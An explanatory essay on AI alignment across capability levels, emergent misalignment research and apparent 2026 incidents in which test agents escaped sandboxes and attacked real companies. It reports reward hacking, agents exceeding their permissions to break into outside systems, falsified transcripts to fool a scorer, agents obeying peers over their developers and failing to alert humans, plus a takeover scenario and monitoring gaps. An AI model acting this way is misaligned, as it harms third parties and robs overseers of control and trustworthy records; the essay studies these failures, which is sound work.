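Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, suggested in 2021 that people in his field often talked past one another because they had different levels of AI capability in mind. Some were thinking of systems less capable than people, some of systems about as capable, and others of systems far more capable. He listed four things that change between these levels.

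The first is competence. A superintelligence would not cause harm by misunderstanding human values, since it could write better ethics papers than any philosopher. It might also understand itself well enough to tell people which inputs would make it misbehave, though they would still have to get it to answer honestly. Both changes make alignment easier, but a system at or above human level could also make plans to gain influence without people recognising them. It might reason with concepts that people couldn't follow, so even its best explanation wouldn't help them check its work.

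Shlegeris originally counted harmful side effects among the problems that competence would solve. One reader objected that an AI whose goal is making paperclips could know that people regard their own extinction as a bad side effect, and not care. By contrast, an AI that finds its method of exploring too dangerous to itself has its own reason to choose a safer one. Shlegeris agreed and took side effects off the list.

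Another reader pointed out that a system could also become able to do something dangerous before it could do it safely. People are far better at AI safety than chimpanzees are, but they may still not be good enough. Likewise, a superintelligence could be better than every human at avoiding accidents and still have one if it attempted something much more hazardous than people ever had.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that the core problem is the same at every level of capability. He calls it an alignment problem when someone asks a system for something and it could have given them what they wanted but gave them something else, whether the system is Google Maps or a superintelligence. Suppose a map application has data on flooded roads but ranks routes only by speed, and sends a driver into the water. Its fault has the same structure as that of an AI with a badly chosen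 goal. Wentworth thinks greater capability mainly changes how much harm a given degree of misalignment does.

The map example supports his claim, as do the coin-collecting agent and the mouse with too many keys. But part of the claim is true by definition, because he says that a problem which occurs at only one level of capability is usually not about alignment. Deception then can't count as evidence against his claim, even if it matters most to the people testing the system. His definition also relies on knowing what a system *could* have done, which is hard to establish if the system may be hiding its abilities.

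Shlegeris thought the definition reasonable but saw interesting differences between the levels, such as how well a system understands itself. Rohin Shah, who then wrote a newsletter on alignment research, agreed that the core problem stays the same but thought the workable solutions could change with capability. For example, a person can check a weak system's plan before it acts, but the same check may be worthless when the plan is too complicated to follow.

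How much this matters depends partly on which systems people have to align without AI help. If they need to align only AIs slightly more capable than they are, those AIs could help align the next generation. Carlsmith considers systems of intermediate ability the most important for this purpose and the most direct responsibility of human researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic about methods developed on weaker systems.

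Shah's position fits the evidence better than the view that the failures are entirely different or the view that they differ only in scale. Narrow systems already show goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking, and they pursue instrumental goals within their own domains. To avoid correction or deceive its developers, a system must represent the people in charge of it, which narrow systems seldom do. Even when a general system does these things, the original fault may be the same as in a narrow one. A map application that ranks routes by the wrong measure will show the same bad route to anyone who tests it, so its makers can find the fault and change the ranking. If an AI hid an equally simple fault during tests, its makers would first have to discover that it existed.

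## Do small trained-in faults spread into dangerous behaviour?

A faulty map application may send drivers down bad roads, but its fault won't spread to other tasks, such as giving medical advice. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example of a fault within one task, in an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

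This was reward hacking, and it was harmless because the agent could only steer a boat in one game. But a language model that learns to cheat at programming can also advise patients, send emails and operate a company's computers. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether a fault learned in one of these activities affects the others.

### From insecure code to malicious advice

Companies often fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it a little further on examples of one particular job. In early 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time, on 6,000 programming requests. Each request was paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it.

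The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), it also wrote that AIs should enslave humans and advised a user fed up with their husband to bake him antifreeze muffins. Nothing in the fine-tuning data mentioned slavery or murder. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

To find the cause of the broad misalignment, the researchers trained one model on the same requests with secure answers. They trained another on the same insecure code, but in examples where users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither model became broadly misaligned. So the flawed code was not enough by itself, and it mattered whether the flaws looked like a betrayal of the user.

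The code-trained model also differed from a "jailbroken" one, which the researchers had fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests. The code-trained model refused to provide a recipe for napalm, but it gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than the jailbroken model did.

How often this happened depended on the questions. The best-known figure, 20% of answers, comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the figure was about 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Selecting the questions this way exaggerated the effect but did not create it, because ordinary GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

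The effect also varied between models. In the original study, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fewer misaligned answers than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked it for code. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open-weight models, training each one twice. Three became misaligned once, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. One of those two, DeepSeek-V3.1, had to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, it said it would "end the friendship", but after training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun.

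If larger models are more susceptible, a fault may spread further as systems improve. But a small model is not necessarily safe. Another team trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad advice instead of insecure code and got misaligned answers 40% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models they tested. However, their test included questions about harm and safety, so some of the misaligned answers may reflect what the models were trained to do rather than a spread to new subjects.

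### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Reward hacking is a more realistic starting point than deliberate training on thousands of security flaws, which no company would do to its main product. It can arise by accident during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. According to CyberScoop, 21 researchers, including some from the nonprofit Redwood Research, worked on a study of this problem that Anthropic released on 21 November 2025.

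The researchers took programming tasks from the company's real training, choosing ones that a model could cheat on. One cheat is to make a program quit before any test runs, so that no test can fail. To ensure that the model would find such tricks, the researchers described them in its instructions or first trained it on invented documents about them. Training then rewarded the cheating, and the model learned to cheat.

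The model also changed in ways unrelated to programming tests. The Decoder reported that it began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned. In some tests it also tried to sabotage safety research. Ordinary conversation-based safety training removed the misalignment from tests that resembled conversations. But up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

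Outsiders can't repeat this experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt it with open models at the UK government's AI Security Institute. All four of their models learned to cheat when their instructions described the tricks, but the cheating did not reliably spread into other misbehaviour. One of the most misaligned models misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average across six tests, mostly because of a single test. In that test, an AI trading assistant could expand its own role by falsely incriminating a colleague, and the model did so 65% of the time. Its rate on each of the other tests was 5.5% or lower. The researchers also had to correct the automatic grading, which had counted gibberish and confusion as misalignment.

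Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that a correct program would fail and cheating would be rewarded. Misalignment rose at about the time the model learned to cheat, and didn't rise in runs where it never learned to. This is good evidence that the cheating caused the rise, rather than some general effect of further training.

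An OpenAI experiment suggests the spread may be more limited. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested a version of the company's o3-mini model that cheated on about 80% of its programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, which checks for malicious or illegal suggestions. But it more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its task. Both faults are much closer to cheating on programming tasks than a wish to enslave humanity is.

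### Why would a fault spread?

The leading explanation is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, from their training text. Fine-tuning on bad behaviour then strengthens whichever character would behave that way, along with that character's other habits.

A calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model starts out treating the answers in its training data as 999 times as likely to come from a helpful assistant as from a malicious one. A helpful assistant leaves an unmentioned security flaw in one program in 100, and a malicious one in every second program. Each flawed example multiplies the odds of malice by 50. After two examples the malicious assistant is 2.5 times as likely as the helpful one, and after three it is about 125 times as likely. If a teacher had asked for the flaws, both assistants would have supplied them, so the examples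 would not change the odds. Training doesn't literally compute such odds, but the calculation fits the results of Betley's two comparisons.

Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona".

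When they then strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned, and when they weakened it in the misaligned versions, those models behaved better. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the behaviour change.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, and found many stories about villains and domination.

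The picture of a single evil character is probably too simple, though. Several of the ten features in GPT-4o have to do with sarcasm, and different kinds of bad advice activate different mixtures of the features. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared separately fine-tuned models and found that activity at three shared locations in one model could only partly replace the corresponding activity in another. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that another proposed sign of misalignment, a sudden turn in the direction of the internal changes during training, did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

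*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead proposes that fine-tuning causes misalignment by wearing away the model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since the models that started out best aligned deteriorated most. But Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version. If the loss of safety training were the whole cause, that version should have deteriorated less, because it had less of that training to lose. The result isn't decisive, because even without that training the model behaved well on most of the test questions before fine-tuning.

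### Giving permission to cheat

The persona explanation suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating with permission is no longer a sign of bad character, so the rest of its behaviour should stay the same. In Anthropic's study, this reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, and the company has begun using it to train Claude.

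Jose and Stastny found that inoculated models scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat, but Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from inoculation in their experiment.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model permission before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as useful and compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended it in debate. Yet after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Developers who relied on the model's stated beliefs would have expected it to be less misaligned.

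Simpler remedies work in some cases. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training DeepSeek-V3.1 after eight of 40 steps, when it had learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding skill but showed no detectable misalignment. Stopping early could avoid misalignment in five of the seven affected training runs while keeping at least 90% of the skill. It never worked for the reckless medical advice, because the misalignment appeared too early. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions they couldn't inspect, they used much smaller training adjustments, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment with little loss of skill.

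Developers can also retrain a model that has already gone wrong. Wang and colleagues reduced misaligned answers in their code-trained GPT-4o to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. Rao and colleagues at first saw a similarly quick recovery in a different model that had learned to give risky financial advice. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when they made the lengths similar, so it's hard to know how far to trust this remedy.

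### Faults that wait for a cue

A more serious worry is that a remedy may hide the fault from the usual tests. In Betley's original study, misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the questions imitated a programming task. Dubiński and colleagues, including Betley, found that this kind of increase also occurs after several common remedies.

After fine-tuning on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When it was told to format its answers as Python code, 25% were misaligned.

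In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment in a comparison that had seemed harmless in Betley's work. They trained the newer GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes. The model behaved well on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions mentioned preparing material for a class. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect.

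Inoculation prompting also left cues behind. After one version, an instruction to be "maximally truth-seeking" was enough to bring out misaligned answers, although it had no such effect on the original model. The problem was smaller when a model learned from its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning, or from examples that included step-by-step reasoning. That may be why the method worked better for Anthropic. Researchers are trying alternatives. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes one in which developers artificially strengthen the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, then remove the boost before anyone uses the model.

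These remedies usually reduce misalignment even when the cue is present. But testers who don't know what was in the training data have little reason to try a cue such as fishing trips.

### An old fault in a different kind of system

Training in these experiments rewarded something its designers didn't want, as it did with the boat. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that the risks are nevertheless "qualitatively new", because models now work in open-ended settings and can reason about how people evaluate them.

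The spread of the fault is the best evidence for that view. An engineer who watched the boat circling could list everything the fault might do, because the agent had only a few controls, but reading all 6,000 insecure programs would not have led an engineer to predict the antifreeze. Retraining a photo classifier can also cause new mistakes elsewhere, but these will all be wrong labels. GPT-4o could connect bad code with murder because it had learned about both from human writing.

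There is also a good case for seeing this as ordinary engineering. Researchers found the effect in a laboratory, compared possible causes and tested remedies, without needing a catastrophe to learn from. Developers can remove the original fault by repairing the tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes developers making 305 repairs to their tasks and checking software during a training run. In one set of tasks, the project's stored history had contained the correct solution. Wang and colleagues also found a possible early warning. The toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before their tests detected any misalignment.

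The danger outside the laboratory is harder to judge. Most of the experiments used deliberately bad answers written by other AI models. When Wang and colleagues instead fine-tuned GPT-4o on human mistakes, including insecure code from real software projects, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned unless the model had also become noticeably incoherent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single misalignment rate can make a loss of ability look like a change in behaviour, and can hide which behaviours have changed.

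The misaligned models were also inconsistent. GPT-4o might threaten humanity in one answer and give sensible advice in the next, unlike an AI that pursues one hidden goal over months. Testers who ask enough of the right questions will soon catch a model that gives a malicious answer one time in 17. The poisoned-recipe model would take longer to catch, because testers would first have to think of asking about fish.

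## What did the 2026 escapes from test environments show?

Most models that researchers have deliberately misaligned could only write alarming answers. In more serious incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, agents they were testing for hacking ability reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Each case was both a security failure and a safety failure, because the intruder was an AI system doing something its makers had not intended. The incidents therefore show how far the comparison with cybersecurity still holds for general-purpose models.

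### Nine days in July

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Such tests measure how much damage a model could do in the wrong hands, so OpenAI turns off some of the safeguards that protect its public products. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. In July the sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, and OpenAI intended every agent to work alone.

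According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble began in May, when agents in training that couldn't find the files they needed started leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. Later that month, an OpenAI team saw an agent using this message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. Staff traced a monitoring alarm on 27 June to agents in an ExploitGym test but decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, closed the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed testing on 7 July. The managers who dealt with the crash had not realized that agents were communicating.

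By the end of the next day, the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. On 10 July one of them found working login details belonging to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Agents broke into the company's own systems on 11 July. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the break-in, and partly by luck. Agents had also broken into OpenAI's research computers, which set off an alarm on 19 July. While investigating, OpenAI staff found stolen Hugging Face logins, and Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation.

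### What were the agents looking for?

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at the company. They had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Their claims about what an agent believed or wanted are based on that written reasoning.

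Most of the agents on the message board had tasks they probably couldn't do. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into through the intended flaw. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

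About an hour after the new board opened, one agent proposed a way to work out the flag for any task without attacking the program. Another soon confirmed that it worked. The agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also search their transcripts to check that they had used the intended flaw. They spent the next few days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

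OpenAI and the outside researchers both published their reports on 26 August, but they disagreed about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They examined 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. However, an AI model classified the motives, and the researchers had no time to check its work closely.

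The two accounts differ less than they seem to. In a summary published with the technical report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that most agents already had the right flag and that many continued because of what they believed about the scorer. In *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the technology newsletter Platformer corrected its earlier reports that the agents were after an answer key.

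The motive affects what would have prevented the attack. If the agents had wanted only the answers, OpenAI could have stopped them by keeping the answers out of reach, and any agent that got one would have had no reason to continue. But an agent trying to satisfy a check it has only read about can't easily tell when it has done enough, and it has a reason to falsify the record of what it did.

### How a rare idea spread

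OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Without human direction, about 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

With so many agents, even a very unusual idea is likely to occur to one of them. If only one agent in 10,000 would think of starting a message board, the chance that at least one of a company's 20,000 agents does so is about 86%, and the others then only have to find the board. Of the 533 agents established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, though some may not have stayed long. Testing agents one at a time would miss this risk, because most of these agents might never have attacked Hugging Face on their own.

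The agents soon divided up the work. One that had taken over another's notes sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them passed some on. Agents made rules for reserving shared equipment and for vetoing one another's plans. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. They sometimes coordinated poorly. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody replied.

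Some agents also took risks for the others. They ran experiments on the scorer that could ruin their own tasks and would produce results only after their own runs had ended. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, said in an interview (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ajeya Cotra*) that many of these volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen the flag that another agent had worked out and expected the scorer to fail them for it. One with plenty of computing time left hesitated, then wrote "Sacrifice rational." The agent that first suggested these experiments withdrew when its turn came.

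This apparent altruism may have a simpler origin. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents on shared tasks, using a tool made for the purpose, and it thinks the habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone. The agent that learned to follow a red "expert" bot made a similar mistake when it kept following the bot even though the bot was going in the wrong order. Both systems had learned to cooperate with or copy others, and did so where they shouldn't have.

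Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was not part of their task. One noted this and continued anyway, giving the reasons "task impossible, peers doing it." Another stopped because it had no permission to damage a real company's systems, but it resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, although the sender had no more authority than it did.

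A few agents refused to take part, and others objected to particular methods. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private data set to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as "social engineering", meaning the manipulation of people to get into a system. The first agent obeyed, though it was already using a computer that agents had broken into. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human to what was happening, but none did.

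### Mistaking real companies for a simulation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Claude broke into real systems in six of them. Four affected the same company, so Anthropic counts three incidents, the earliest from April.

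Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of its test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment, had left the connection open. Claude's instructions, although they said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, told it to break into a fictional organisation's systems and set no limits on where it could look. When it came across real companies, it mistook them for part of the exercise.

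The three incidents involved different models, which reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but did not stop for that reason |
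| Claude Mythos 5 | Put malicious software in a public library, from which 15 real systems downloaded and ran it | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea |
| An internal research model | Broke into a company's application after failing to reach its fictional target | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

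Here the models mistook the real world for a test, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will recognise a real test. Security tests often include realistic details, so a model that knows this has some reason to dismiss real details as part of the test. In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 decided that even a company it knew to be real must be part of the exercise.

Anthropic sees a hopeful pattern because its newest model was the one that stopped, but it warns against reading much into three separate incidents. Even if the three responses were unrelated to the models' ages, there would be a one-in-six chance of them improving with each newer model. The situations also differed, and the newest model stopped only after it had broken in.

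### An operational failure or an alignment failure?

Anthropic calls its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software through which a model runs. Anthropic found no sign that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. Claude had been told to break into a target, and people had given it false information about where it was.

That explains why the attacks began, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. A model that attacks a real system by mistake should stop when it realises the mistake. Anthropic could have prevented all three incidents by closing the internet connection, but a better-behaved model would have done less damage even with the connection open. Anthropic partly accepts this, saying that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed.

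OpenAI puts more of the blame on its models. It identifies four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

OpenAI traces these patterns to training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice website that had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer and changed the time, and training rewarded it for succeeding. OpenAI found that this kind of tampering became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack. The company's summary illustrates reward hacking with the boat that circled a lagoon, but the research model could apply what it had learned to any computer it reached.

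OpenAI's technical report nevertheless calls the incident an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this treats the problem as far too ordinary. He argues that developers will always set some impossible tasks by mistake, and that they deliberately make models persistent because persistence is useful. He also expects communication between agents to become normal, so an approach to alignment that fails when these conditions coincide will fail again. He doubts that developers can keep up by blocking one form of cheating after another, since the underlying problem is that the models look for ways to cheat.

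Mowshowitz is right that impossible tasks are not rare, since ExploitGym contains many. But OpenAI plans to do more than block particular cheats. It is training models to report a broken task or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. Mowshowitz approves of most of these measures but objects that they will stop working as models become more capable. The events of July can't show whether he is right about that.

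One result favours OpenAI's more ordinary explanation. In a test of how often models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. A strong drive to break into other people's computers would probably be harder to suppress. The same reduction would lower the chance that at least one of the 20,000 imaginary agents starts a message board from 86% to about 2%. However, OpenAI devised the test after the incident, and a model could follow the instructions in familiar situations but not in new ones.

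Models from companies other than OpenAI also cheat. Platformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, in a study of cybersecurity tests, found that every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. The study does not show that every model would go as far as attacking another company. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of other companies' agents setting up improvised message boards. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that no lab had a robust solution and that his company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

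### Familiar weaknesses and an unusual intruder

Some of the causes of the break-ins were very familiar. Claude got into real companies through faults such as weak passwords. OpenAI's agents used exposed logins and previously unreported software flaws. OpenAI concludes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and recommends established precautions, such as giving each program only the access it needs and separating systems.

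Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) takes a similar view, treating the attack mainly as a sign of what hospitals, banks and public utilities may soon face. Hugging Face needed to close the same security holes whether a criminal had sent the agents or they had come on their own.

When OpenAI closed the known weaknesses in early July, it held the agents off for only about two days, because they still had a reason to look for others. An ordinary company can do little about an attacker's motives, but OpenAI's attacker was its own model, which it could retrain or switch off once it knew that the model was attacking.

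The attack should have been easy to detect. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and OpenAI says that its system for monitoring their reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it wasn't running that system on these tests. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations that Claude attacked, and neither had noticed anything.

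But agents also tried to falsify the evidence. According to Wijk and colleagues, at least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts they read showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. These entries were small, obvious trials, and the agents were almost always trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The agents did not alter their written reasoning, so a reader could see them planning the deception.

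The two reports seem to conflict on how much of the tampering worked. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but the outside researchers found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. The reports may be about different logs. Either way, the altered records could mislead an investigator who later relied on them, whoever the agents had meant to fool.

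The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, to analyse most of them. A small share of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The investigators caught the model making errors and describing agents' conduct too charitably. They saw no sign that it was lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

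The known damage was recoverable. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and replaced stolen logins. It found no sign that anyone had altered its public models and data sets, though SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* points out that this rests on the company's own investigation. OpenAI rebuilt the research systems agents had broken into, and by the end of July it had shut down the research model and locked its files away.

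Some of this was luck. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control ended their runs, but they don't know what. The agents stopped more than a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were involved.

Less is publicly known about what happened next. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. The outside investigation did not cover this episode. Platformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued that the public evidence doesn't rule out that agents left hidden copies of themselves running, though he doubted that they had.

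Cotra (2026) takes that possibility seriously as a route to disaster. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that, in her personal view, the attack seemed to have gone "more than 50% of the way" to a complete takeover by AI. She was comparing it with the reward hacks known six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test or open an answer file. She means the distance covered, not a 50% chance of a takeover.

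In the scenario she describes, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and disable the systems meant to find it. They then recruit newer models as the company hands over more of its work. She expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, by roughly the end of February 2027.

The July agents had some of the abilities that this would require. They worked towards shared aims for days, handed projects on when their own runs ended and got into the computers of the company that ran them. But they were trying to pass a test, and hardly any showed an interest in hiding from people. Cotra thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators. Her critics can reply that the motive to fool people is most of what was still missing. Nobody has a way to measure how much was missing, so her figure is best read as an expert's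 alarm at how quickly things had changed.

The incidents also mean that test environments need better security. Companies could once treat a sandbox as a fairly safe place to make mistakes, because a model that failed there harmed nobody. Anthropic now says test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in.

Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 23,500, which would be excellent for a spam filter. To have a 99% chance of no break-ins in the same number of runs, Anthropic would need to cut the rate to about one in 14 million. That calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but four of the six break-ins came from the same faulty test. Correcting that test would have prevented all four, and repeating it would have produced more.

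## Can tests on today's systems show how stronger ones will fail?

OpenAI and Anthropic could study the July break-ins and change how they train and test their models because the known damage was recoverable. Those changes will help more with stronger systems if those systems fail in similar ways. Developers can find most failures while they are small if failures grow only in scale, but if failures change in kind, a long run of successful tests may be a poor guide to how the most important system will behave.

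Small tests can mislead, and a slender steel column is a good example. Each extra tonne on top shortens the column by the same tiny amount, so an engineer who measured only the shortening would see a straight line and no sign that at some load the column will bow sideways and collapse. Engineers can predict the collapse anyway, because in the 18th century Leonhard Euler worked out how the load that causes it depends on the column's length, shape and stiffness. So people can foresee even a change in kind if they understand its cause. AI researchers have no equivalent of Euler's formula for misalignment, and mostly have to extrapolate from the trends they measure in today's systems.

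### The case for continuity

In 2016, most discussion of AI accidents was about hypothetical superintelligences. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues tried to change that with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed five problems that researchers could study on existing systems. Their running example was a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that was the quickest way across the room, cover its own cameras so that it saw no mess, try something dangerous while learning, or meet conditions its training had not included. The fifth problem was how to supervise the robot when people have time to check only a little of its work.

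"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) predicted the type of fault much better than the form it took. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to satisfy an automatic scorer, which is reward hacking, one of the paper's five problems. But studying a cleaning robot would not have led anyone to expect about 700 agents to divide up an attack on another company.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, gave a more recent version of the case in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025). He expected AI to reach AGI-level technical abilities within two to four years, in systems that would largely be scaled-up versions of existing models. If so, researchers can develop safety methods on current models and expect much of what they learn to carry over. Barak also doubts that a method which shows no sign of working today will work on a future system, and concludes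 that nobody should count on a brilliant idea arriving later.

Barak doesn't think continuity makes safety easy. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but took 50 years to cut its death rate per kilometre roughly a hundredfold. AI developers have much less time. They also have no single outcome to track, as aviation does with safe landings, because a general system can go wrong in as many ways as people can.

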